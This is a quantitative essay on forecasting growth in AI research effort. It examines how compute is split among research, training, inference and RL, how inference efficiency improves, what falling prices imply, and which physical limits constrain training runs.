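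The breakdowns also don't show how much compute goes to AI agents doing research inside the company. Those agents run inference, but an accountant would presumably count that compute as R&D. The even split at OpenAI therefore doesn't show what share of inference goes to research, a share that the 25-fold calculation holds constant.

### Separating a one-time shift from lasting growth

Let $C$ be total computing capacity and $\sigma$ the share used for AI research. Research compute is $\sigma C$, so its yearly growth factor is the growth factor of $\sigma$ times that of $C$. Capacity can grow as long as companies keep adding chips, but $\sigma$ cannot exceed 100%.

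Suppose capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and the share for research rises from 10% to 40% over two years, doubling each year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| Share for AI research | 10% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Research compute | 10 | 50 | 250 | 625 |
| Growth of research compute | | 5-fold | 5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Compute for everything else | 90 | 200 | 375 | 938 |

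Research compute grows fivefold a year for the two years in which compute shifts to it from other uses, then returns to growing 2.5-fold a year. It remains four times as high as it would have been without the shift. Compute for the other uses grows only 2.2-fold in the first year and 1.9-fold in the second. If all the research compute went to running AI researchers and inference efficiency rose tenfold a year, research effort would grow 50-fold a year during the shift and 25-fold a year afterwards.

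In year five, research compute is 391 times its original level. A forecaster who saw only the first two years and extended their fivefold annual growth would expect 3,125 times. That mistake is easy to catch by calculating the implied share, because research would need 320% of all the hardware. A use that already has a share $\sigma$ of compute can gain at most a factor of $1/\sigma$ from further shifts in allocation, or 2.5 once its share is 40%.

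OpenAI's compute in 2025 shows how much a shift can distort one year's growth. Its capacity quadrupled while the share for inference rose from 26% to about half, so inference compute grew about 7.5-fold and R&D compute only 2.7-fold. The 7.5 breaks down into a factor of 3 from growth in the world's chips, 1.3 from OpenAI's larger share of them, and 1.9 from the shift towards inference. Only the first of these could continue for many years. (The figures are rough, because they combine shares of yearly spending with capacity at the end of each year.)

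The share $\sigma$ and the total $C$ also affect each other. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that demand was outrunning supply, even though the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of AI chips rose by around 30% during 2026. In such a market, a company that moves chips from customers to research gives up revenue it could have spent on more chips, so a rapid rise in $\sigma$ may slow the growth of $C$. Some companies may accept that tradeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

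### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), reasoning techniques then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Tripling post-training was also far cheaper. When post-training is 1% of the total cost, tripling it raises the total by about 2%, while tripling pretraining roughly triples the total.

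In Epoch AI's illustrative figures, the tenfold gain from reasoning training would have let OpenAI match GPT-4.5 by spending $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 or a larger model. But post-training takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial is slower and more expensive on a larger model. It also requires high-quality training problems, which take time to design and collect. OpenAI was short of time, since Anthropic's models had been doing better at coding and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result in August 2025.

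An outside reconstruction suggests that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's. But OpenAI's R&D compute budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. An analyst who looked only at final runs would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was using less compute.

### Why RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months

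OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier. At that pace, RL compute would grow 1,000-fold a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold a year.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated how long RL compute could keep growing tenfold every four months. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute o1's RL took, so Epoch looked at similar models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores close to o1's, used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for RL, around 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Nvidia and Microsoft used much less for their reasoning models, but those models had first been trained on other models' written reasoning, which makes them a poor guide to o1. The largest training runs at the time exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. If o1 used about as much RL compute as DeepSeek-R1, RL compute would have to grow about 170-fold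 to match those runs, which would take about nine months at that rate. After that, it can't grow much faster than total training compute.

The arithmetic for RL compute is the same as for research compute, but the growth is faster. If a training budget grows fourfold a year and RL's share of it grows fivefold in one year, from 10% to 50%, RL compute grows twentyfold that year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 |
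|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| RL's share | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| RL compute | 10 | 200 | 800 |
| Pretraining compute | 90 | 200 | 800 |

RL compute grows 20-fold in the first year but only fourfold in the second, because RL's share of the budget cannot rise fivefold again. That would take it from 50% to 250%. A developer who gave up pretraining altogether could double the share to 100%, which would increase RL compute at most eightfold in the second year and could be done only once.

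Pretraining compute grows only 2.2-fold in the year that compute shifts toward RL. A forecaster who includes the 20-fold rise in RL compute but also assumes that pretraining compute grows fourfold counts some of the hardware twice and overstates pretraining compute by a factor of 1.8.

Forecasters who use published totals can count the growth of RL compute twice. When Denain and Wu estimate the compute used to train a model, they include both pretraining and post-training. If a forecaster takes the growth of physical training compute from such totals, that factor already includes the growth of RL compute. The separate factor for post-training should then cover only gains from other sources, such as better recipes and better problems.

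### What happened with GPT-6

In the same 2025 essay, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be too large to scale up cheaply and OpenAI was about to receive many more chips. Epoch was unsure because good pretraining data or RL problems might run short, and because "training compute" is hard to define when a large model writes the training data for a smaller one.

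OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the prediction appears to have been right. 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says the model is OpenAI's largest training project so far and was pretrained on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. Epoch AI had estimated that training GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do the same work in 36 to 165 days, and by the end of 2025 most of OpenAI's computing power came from chips newer and faster than the H100.

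It is less clear how fast OpenAI's training compute is now growing, since that also depends on the type of chip and the length of the run. OpenAI has not returned to using about 100 times more compute for each numbered generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern, so GPT-6 would have needed about 10²⁹. Running at full speed for a year, 100,000 H100s would perform only about 3 × 10²⁷. Growth of four- or fivefold a year is much more plausible. OpenAI's launch statement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits big bets on both pretraining and RL.

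### The best balance between training and inference

Developers also have to divide compute between training a better model and running the one they have. Ege Erdil argues in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that the two amounts should usually be similar.

Erdil started by observing that training a model took about as much compute as a year of inference, though there was no obvious reason the two should match. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, so training took as much compute as generating about 30 trillion tokens.

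Erdil's explanation is that developers can trade training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. Training a smaller model on more data, for example, reduces the compute needed for every later answer. Having a model produce many answers and choosing the best one lets a developer get by with less training. A survey by Villalobos and Atkinson found that using ten times more of one kind of compute typically reduces the need for the other by a little less than a factor of ten. A company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could instead use 10 for training and about 10 for inference, cutting its total from 101 to about 20 with no loss of quality.

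In general, suppose that increasing training compute by $\beta$ factors of ten allows a developer to cut inference compute by $\alpha$ factors of ten. Starting from training compute $T$ and inference compute $I$, the total after moving a distance $t$ along this trade-off is

$$10^{\beta t}\,T + 10^{-\alpha t}\,I.$$

If the starting point is already the cheapest, the derivative at $t = 0$ must be zero, which gives

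$$\beta T = \alpha I \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{T}{T+I} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the best split is half and half. If ten times more training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 100, $\alpha$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 1, so two thirds should go to training. A company with 300 units would then spend 200 on training and 100 on inference. Splitting them 150 and 150 would be wasteful, because the company could get the same performance with about 189 for training and 95 for inference, a total of about 283.

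The survey gives the largest range over which each technique works, which allows a rough estimate of the best split of compute between training and inference. Training a smaller model for longer trades 1.2 orders of magnitude in training for 0.7 in inference, so 37% of compute should go to training. Sampling many answers trades 3 orders of magnitude in training for 6 in inference when checking answers takes little compute, which puts the training share at 67%. When checking takes a lot of compute, the trade is 1 for 1.45 and the training share is 59%. None of these splits is close to the 10:1 ratio needed for one use of compute to be far larger than the other.

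The argument's most important condition is that developers have not used up the available trade-offs between training and inference compute. If they have already cut inference compute as far as known techniques allow and inference still uses most of their compute, more training won't help. Erdil also assumes that developers know how much demand to expect at each level of performance, and sets aside the fact that inference happens later, when compute is cheaper. Memory speed may also limit inference more than training.

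OpenAI's even split in 2025 looks like a confirmation, but Erdil's calculation has no place for experiments. The final runs in OpenAI's 2024 budget cost less than a third as much as inference. The rule fits the 2025 split better if R&D as a whole counts as the cost of training, which is reasonable only if a larger final run needs proportionally more experiments. (How far a shortage of compute for experiments holds back research is a subject for "From research effort to the speed of AI progress".)

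### What to assume when the best split moves

Erdil's optimal shares don't depend on the size of the budget. As long as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, a company whose compute grows 2.5-fold should increase both training and inference 2.5-fold. That supports the constant split in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation, at least as a starting point.

When new techniques change $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the best split between training and inference changes too. If training's best share rises from a half to two thirds of the budget, inference's share falls from a half to a third. A projection should treat this as a one-time change, spread over the years the company takes to adjust, that multiplies training compute by 1.33 and inference compute by 0.67. It should not include either factor in the long-run growth rate. A deliberate cap on training, covered in "Estimating the effect of a pause, a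 cap or a reallocation of compute", needs a different calculation because it forces a company away from the best split.

The same reasoning applies to RL and pretraining, provided their gains multiply. The best share for RL then depends on how much a given percentage increase in each kind of compute is worth. Under Ord's estimate, explained in "Estimating the yearly gain from post-training", performance gains from RL grow with the cube root of RL compute, so the best share is a quarter. If RL's slope were twice as steep, it would be 40%, and if RL compute were worth as much as pretraining compute, as Epoch AI suggested for late 2024, it would be half. On Ord's figures, the developer who moved RL from 10% to half of the budget moved too much, because the extra RL was worth a factor of 1.7 but pretraining compute fell by a factor of 1.8.

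These slopes also show how much of a threefold yearly gain from post-training could come from RL compute once its share stops rising.

| Growth of RL compute in a year | Gain with Ord's slope | Gain with twice the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold (share rises from 10% to half) | 2.7-fold | 7.4-fold |
| 4-fold (grows with a leading company's budget) | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 2.5-fold (grows with new capacity worldwide) | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold |

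With Ord's slope, keeping a threefold annual gain in the forecast after the shift would require another 1.9-fold each year from better recipes, data and problems while the budget grows fourfold a year. The required gain would rise to 2.2-fold once the budget grows only as fast as the world's new capacity.

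## Converting better models into AI research labour

The number of AI researchers a company can run on a given set of chips depends on how much compute each copy needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that each doubling of effective training compute very roughly halves the compute needed to run a model of given ability, so the same chips can run about twice as many copies. The footnote to that assumption derives a much smaller reduction for language models, but the projection doesn't use it.

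### The derivation in the footnote

Training compute $T$ is proportional to the number of parameters $N$ times the number of training tokens $D$, while the compute needed to generate a token depends mainly on $N$. The Chinchilla study found that parameters and training data should grow in step, so

$$T \propto N \times D, \qquad N \propto D \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N \propto \sqrt{T}.$$

Suppose a developer has a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. A year later, better algorithms let a model half the size, trained on half as much text, perform just as well. The new model takes a quarter of the compute to train, a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, but each copy takes half the compute to run, so inference efficiency only doubles. In general, a gain of $G$ in effective training compute raises inference efficiency by a factor of $\sqrt{G}$.

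The same footnote cites a 2021 study by Jones of a simple board game, in which a tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold reduction in compute during play. That is slightly better than one for one, and it supports the rate in the main text. But a better-trained game-playing program can presumably get by with searching fewer moves ahead, as well as with a smaller network. For a language model, the closest equivalent to searching less is reasoning for less time or generating fewer candidate answers, which saves a lot of compute only if the model was doing a lot of either.

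If effective training compute grows by a factor of $G$ a year, inference efficiency by $G^{\gamma}$ and inference compute by 2.5, then research effort grows by $2.5 \times G^{\gamma}$. The exponent $\gamma$ is 0.5 under the footnote's square-root rule, 1 in the main text and 1.18 for the board game. The table uses the unrounded values of $G$, which are 13.5 without post-training and 40.5 with it.

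| Exchange rate | Research effort without post-training | Research effort with post-training | Factor added by post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule | 9-fold | 16-fold | 1.7 |
| One for one | 34-fold | 101-fold | 3 |
| Board game | 53-fold | 194-fold | 3.6 |

Under the square-root rule, inference efficiency improves 3.7-fold a year without post-training and 6.4-fold with it, so the threefold gain from post-training contributes only a factor of 1.7. AI research effort still doubles about every 3.8 months without post-training and every 3.0 months with it.

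These totals could be too low, because the rule accounts for the model's size but not for how well the chips run it. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measured 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running agents. Replacing 2.5 with that figure raises the totals to 17-fold and 29-fold, but it comes from a single year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, which would give totals of 12-fold and 22-fold.

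The totals could also be too high, because the derivation applies better to improved algorithms than to larger compute budgets. Extra chips let a small model match a large one only if the developer trains the small one on far more text than would otherwise be optimal. In the previous section, 1.2 orders of magnitude of extra training compute saved 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute. At that rate, 4.5-fold annual growth in physical compute would cut the inference compute needed for a given ability 2.4-fold a year, but the technique would reach its limit in under two years. After that, only the threefold annual gain in algorithms would reduce the inference compute needed, by a factor of 1.7 a year, and research effort would grow 4.3-fold a year. Distillation might extend the limit. Otherwise, the additional training compute would have to go into more capable models.

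### What the 500-fold price fall contains

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their tenfold figure on the fall in price between OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that scored 64.8 on MMLU, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 73.0.

The older model had 175 billion parameters and the newer one has 8 billion, which accounts for a factor of 22. If performance per dollar rose by a factor of 1.35 to 1.49 each year, cheaper hardware would account for another factor of 2.0 to 2.5 over the 27 months between the two prices. That leaves a factor of roughly 9 to 12 for everything else, including better serving software and thinner profit margins. The share due to margins is unknown, but Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earned a gross margin of about 50% on its GPT models in 2026. If the same was true in 2022, selling the newer model at cost would explain a factor of two.

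Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 (the footnote gives 2023), 20 months after OpenAI released text-davinci-003. A 22-fold reduction in size over 20 months is 6.4-fold a year, which matches the square-root rule's result when post-training is included. One pair of models can't confirm the rule, but this pair doesn't support a tenfold gain from smaller models alone.

A price comparison at a fixed score also includes any post-training that helped the cheaper model reach that score. OpenAI had already fine-tuned text-davinci-003, so the comparison leaves out the gains from that fine-tuning but includes developers' post-training progress between the two releases. Multiplying the price-based tenfold figure by another three for post-training therefore counts some progress twice.

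Hardware gains are also counted twice, because the 2.5-fold growth in inference compute already reflects faster chips, and cheaper computation is one reason prices fell. Dividing the tenfold fall in prices by the yearly hardware gain leaves a 6.7- to 7.4-fold fall, which reduces the growth in research effort to 17- to 19-fold a year with post-training included. Removing the effect of thinner margins would reduce this growth further. The price data and the training data therefore support 75-fold growth only if the one-for-one rate holds.

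### Measurements of falling costs

A better estimate would count all the tokens a model needs to finish a task and remove the effects of hardware and profit margins. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (*The Price of Progress*, 2025) come closest. They multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, so a model that writes longer answers counts as more expensive. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

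The price fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions in GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition maths problems. Open-weight models should sell close to cost, since anyone with the hardware can offer them. Their prices fell more slowly, 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold a year. Dividing by the fall in hardware costs leaves annual declines of 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9. Both intervals include the two figures from the square-root rule but exclude a tenfold gain.

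The estimated gain depends heavily on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the hardware-adjusted gain fell to 1.9-fold in maths, and running costs rose slightly on the science questions. They think this is because developers optimise many models for other purposes, such as speed. Their estimate of technical progress also includes better data and distillation, so it overlaps with some of what the projection credits to post-training. Tadepalli combines the science result with three training-side estimates and arrives at 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5- to 7.5-fold. That would make research effort grow about 6-fold.

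Epoch AI's latest estimate looks much more favourable to the original projection. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in maths, science and games. The most striking example is GPQA Diamond, where OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question, and within 18 months GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents.

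The 13-fold average covers a rate that slows sharply over time. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If that explains the difference, the later rate is the better guide to technical progress. Dividing that rate by the 1.49-fold hardware gain that Epoch AI reports gives 3.2-fold, the same as the open-weight estimate.

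But it may not be the whole explanation. The price of a new ability may also fall faster because developers haven't yet had time to optimise it, or because distillation works best with a much better model to learn from. Gundlach and colleagues see a similar pattern, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. An AI that had only just matched human researchers would be at the expensive end, where costs fall fastest. We can't tell from public prices how much of that fall would be technical, and companies don't publish how many operations their models need per task.

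Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gets a far lower figure from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. Zhu's index measures prices across the whole market, whereas Roodman looks for the cheapest way to reach a given score. A company running AI researchers would do the same, so Roodman's method suits the projection better. Zhu's estimate also depends on which benchmarks are included, as the other studies' estimates probably do. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changes the ranking of models, but it changes the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, or a factor of 1.6.

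| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | After removing hardware gains | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman, average | 13-fold | 8.7-fold | 22-fold |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after a level is reached | 4.7-fold | 3.2-fold | 8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models | 4.6- to 4.7-fold | 3.2- to 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.5-fold |

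The last column multiplies by 2.5 for growth in inference compute. All four rows already include any effect of post-training on the benchmark scores, so they are alternatives to both the 25-fold and 75-fold figures. For copies of fixed ability, a central figure of about 8-fold seems reasonable, but 22-fold is possible if the rapid early price falls mostly reflect better technology.

### How many agents the hardware can run

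Projecting the number of AI researchers requires a starting number as well as a growth rate. Epoch AI has estimated how many agents, meaning continuously running sessions of a model, the chips shipped through 2027 could run. Li and Bye (2026) explain the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. Chip production depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, so the estimate starts from projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027. It converts these into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

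The result for frontier models is the 30 to 170 million agents mentioned in the previous section. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs, so those agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time workers. Delays in building data centres could postpone this. The comparison does not adjust for differences in speed or quality.

The number of agents depends heavily on the choice of model. Stewart gives 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the same chips could run one copy of the stronger model or 30 to 60 copies of the weaker one. The weaker copies might get more research done if the work is running thousands of routine tests, but extra copies add little when the task is deciding which of two research programmes to abandon and the model can't judge the question.

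The number of research agents that a given stock of chips can run also depends on how much text each agent has to process. Epoch AI modelled an open model, Kimi K2.6, running on all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could produce only 500 million, a fortieth as many. Processing a long input takes more computation, and for every new token the chips must read back their stored record of the whole text. Research agents often work with large code bases and long histories of experiments, so a forecaster who takes output per chip from short conversations will greatly overestimate how many agents the chips can run.

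Some forecasts give the number of AI copies and their speed separately. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projects that a leading company at the end of 2027 will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. That is about 50 million times as much thinking as one person does in the same period. Fifty million copies at human speed would do the same amount of thinking, but they might have more trouble with a problem whose steps must be done in order.

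Chips also lose total output when they run fewer copies of a model at higher speed, because they read the model's parameters from memory once for a whole batch of users. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation for one rack of 72 chips, cutting the number of simultaneous users from about 870 to 87 makes the model only 1.4 times as fast for each user and reduces total output by a factor of seven. Specialised inference chips, which AI 2027 assumes, may lose less output for the same gain in speed.

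### Copies or ability

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it conservative to treat a better model as equivalent to more copies of an older one. They note that the best human researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers, though humans differ only modestly in brain size and years of education. They also point out that people tend to use models close to the frontier even though they could run many more copies of an older one.

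That is good evidence that users value ability, but it also means the number of copies grows more slowly than in the baseline. Suppose a company always runs its best model and trains it with the optimal ratio of parameters to data. If physical training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the model gets √4.5, or 2.1, times as large. If inference compute grows 2.5-fold, the number of copies then rises by only about 18% a year. Nearly all of the progress goes into making each copy more capable, so the forecaster needs to know how much more research a more capable copy does, which can't be determined from training compute or token prices.

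Longer reasoning could reduce the number of frontier-level workers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Because hardware also became cheaper, that corresponds to 4- to 26-fold more compute. If inference compute grew only 2.5-fold, a company that always used the record-holder could complete about 10% to 60% as many tasks as the year before. This estimate rests on a handful of record-setting models, and a sensible company would reserve them for its hardest problems. Still, a forecaster who multiplies the fall in prices by the rise in benchmark scores wrongly assumes that the newest model's ability is available at the price of last year's performance.

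For some purposes, copies and ability are interchangeable. Tadepalli counts better work on a task that AI can already do as a gain in efficiency, on the assumption that one excellent result is worth some number of adequate ones. This is plausible for a single task, such as writing a test for a piece of code, and much less so for research as a whole, where some steps may be beyond every copy. ("From research effort to the speed of AI progress" covers models built on that distinction.)

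### When an improvement makes each answer more expensive

If a post-training improvement is worth a factor $G$ in training compute but multiplies inference compute by $c$, a developer who wants only more copies of the old quality can run

$$\frac{\sqrt{G}}{c}$$

times as many under the square-root rule. An improvement worth tenfold in training compute that also makes each answer ten times as expensive would reduce the number of copies to about a third. To break even, it would have to be worth a hundredfold. At the one-for-one exchange rate it would leave the number unchanged, but a forecaster who ignored the cost of inference would still record a tenfold increase.

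A post-training improvement may make each copy of a model do better research by thinking for longer. If this takes ten times as much compute, the same compute could run ten copies without the improvement. If ten copies do ten times as much research as one, the improved copy must be ten times as productive to match them. But parallel researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If research output rises with the number of copies to the power of 0.6 (an invented figure), ten copies do about four times as much as one, so the improved copy needs to be only about four times as productive.

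Many short attempts work well when a computer can check the answers with little compute, for example by running a program's tests. Longer thinking is better when an early mistake would spoil everything after it, or when checking an answer takes almost as much skill as producing it. Research includes both kinds of work, so a company would probably use both methods. If it used the tenfold setting on a tenth of its tasks, average compute per task would rise 1.9-fold and the number of tasks it could complete would fall by about half. Using that setting on every task would cut the number by nine tenths.

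For copies of fixed ability, the relevant post-training gain is the equal-length gain of 1.1- to 1.5-fold a year. Under the square-root rule, this multiplies the annual growth in research effort by 1.05 to 1.2, so effort grows about 10- to 11-fold a year instead of 16-fold.

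## Projecting over several years with ranges and limits

The simplest way to project a decade of growth is to raise this year's factor to the tenth power, which assumes that every trend lasts ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more careful in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Their scenarios for the coming decade start from a limit on how far training runs can grow, and the average yearly rate comes out at about half of today's 25-fold unless a software feedback loop sets in. In such a loop, AI systems improve AI software, and the better software speeds up the next improvement. (How likely that is belongs to "From research effort to the speed of AI progress".)

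| Growth over ten years (average per year) | Coming decade, no feedback loop | Coming decade, feedback loop | Decade after human parity, conservative | Decade after human parity, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10⁴ (2.5-fold) | 10⁴ (2.5-fold) | none | 10³ (2-fold) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10³ (2-fold) | 10⁹ (8-fold) | 10⁴ (2.5-fold) | 10⁷ (5-fold) |
| Inference compute | 10⁴ (2.5-fold) | 10⁴ (2.5-fold) | 10³ (2-fold) | 10⁴ (2.5-fold) |
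| AI research effort | 10¹¹ (12-fold) | 10¹⁷ (50-fold) | 10⁷ (5-fold) | 10¹⁴ (25-fold) |

Each total is the product of the three rows above it, which assumes the one-for-one exchange between training and inference. Under the square-root rule, the total for the scenario without a feedback loop is about 3 × 10⁷ (5.6-fold a year) instead of 10¹¹.

The paper's text doesn't always match its tables. For the coming decade with a feedback loop, the text gives 10¹⁶ because it multiplies a ten-million-fold rise in effective training compute by a further factor of a million and gets 10¹² instead of 10¹³. A later discrepancy in the web version matters more. The paper argues there that a century's worth of technological progress in ten years would take at most a 10,000-fold increase in research effort, and that current trends would deliver at least "a ten billion-fold increase" after parity, even if compute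 stops scaling and algorithms slow down. Those are the conditions of the conservative scenario, for which the table gives ten million. The argument still holds with the table's figure, which is 1,000 times the required increase. Under the square-root rule, the conservative total would be 10⁵, only ten times the required increase.

The conservative scenario also makes a more optimistic assumption than its name suggests. In their projection for the coming decade without a feedback loop, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that algorithmic efficiency rises 5.4-fold for every tenfold rise in training compute. Four such rises in compute give an 835-fold gain in efficiency, which they round to 1,000. After parity, however, they assume that algorithms improve 10,000-fold while training compute stays constant. An enormous supply of AI researchers might make that possible, but under the earlier rule algorithms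 wouldn't improve and research effort would only double each year.

### How long a gain lasts

None of these tables has a row for post-training, so all the ten-year totals leave out the threefold yearly gain that raised 25 to 75. The paper gives no reason for the omission. If the gain lasted the whole decade, it would contribute a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and raise the 10¹¹ total to nearly 6 × 10¹⁵. If it lasted two years, it would contribute a factor of 9, or an average of about 1.25-fold a year over the decade.

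The logarithm of total growth is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor multiplied by the number of years. In practice, forecasters have more room for error in the number of years. For example, the logarithm of the total is twice as large if a gain is fourfold a year rather than twofold, but five times as large if the gain lasts ten years rather than two.

A gain can also fade gradually. Suppose post-training gives a threefold gain this year, and the logarithm of each later year's gain is 70% of the previous year's. The next two gains are then 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold. The combined gain after ten years is 35-fold, and it would never pass 39-fold.

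### How much larger training runs can get

The paper says that the biggest training runs can grow by "another 10,000x" before they reach power and other limits. Its source is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which concludes that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, but only 400 times that of Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate. A run 10,000 times larger than Grok 4 would take 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 25 times the run that Epoch AI considers probably feasible by 2030.

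| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030, in FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 20 to 600 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 40 to 4,000 |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 200 to 10,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 120 to 400,000 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 6,000 to 200,000 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It based its estimate of the power needed on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI assumed that chips would do four times as much work per watt, that less precise arithmetic would halve power use, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these cut the requirement by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. Without longer runs, it would be 17 gigawatts. The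 *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts.

Newer data suggest that power is less of an obstacle than it looked. The same analysis had projected about 30 gigawatts for AI data centres in the United States by 2030, and the world's AI data centres had already reached that level by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The largest single site drew about 1.04 gigawatts in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it as New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. The power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, one site would reach 6 gigawatts around the end of 2028 and 17 in early 2030. But Epoch AI expects no site with much more computing capacity than New Carlisle until the second half of 2027, so the next doubling may come late.

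Chips may now be the tighter constraint. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video, cites supply-chain data for 2025 in which four chip designers used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only 12% of its advanced logic dies. AI companies can still take logic production away from phones and laptops, but the study points out that growth in packaging and memory has to come from new factories, which take years to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nonetheless estimates that chip production could support a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, if investment continues.

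Latency limits the size of training runs because each step has to wait for the one before it, and a larger model needs more steps in sequence. Beyond some size, no number of extra chips would finish the run in time, but that limit is far off. Data may become a limit sooner, since developers could use up most of the good natural text this decade. Genewein and colleagues think machine-written text, simulations and RL could make up for the shortage, but they leave open how much it will slow progress.

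Money and time could slow growth in training compute well before any physical limit does. In the podcast *AI in 2040*, Edelman of Epoch AI expects this growth to fall from fivefold a year to between 2.5- and threefold once runs stop getting longer, though Edelman and fellow Epoch AI researcher Sevilla still think a run of about 10²⁹ FLOP is likely by 2030. Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI completed its first Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says sites with ten times the power usually take one to three years. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If that refers to the logarithmic rate, growth would fall from fivefold a year to between 1.5- and 1.7-fold.

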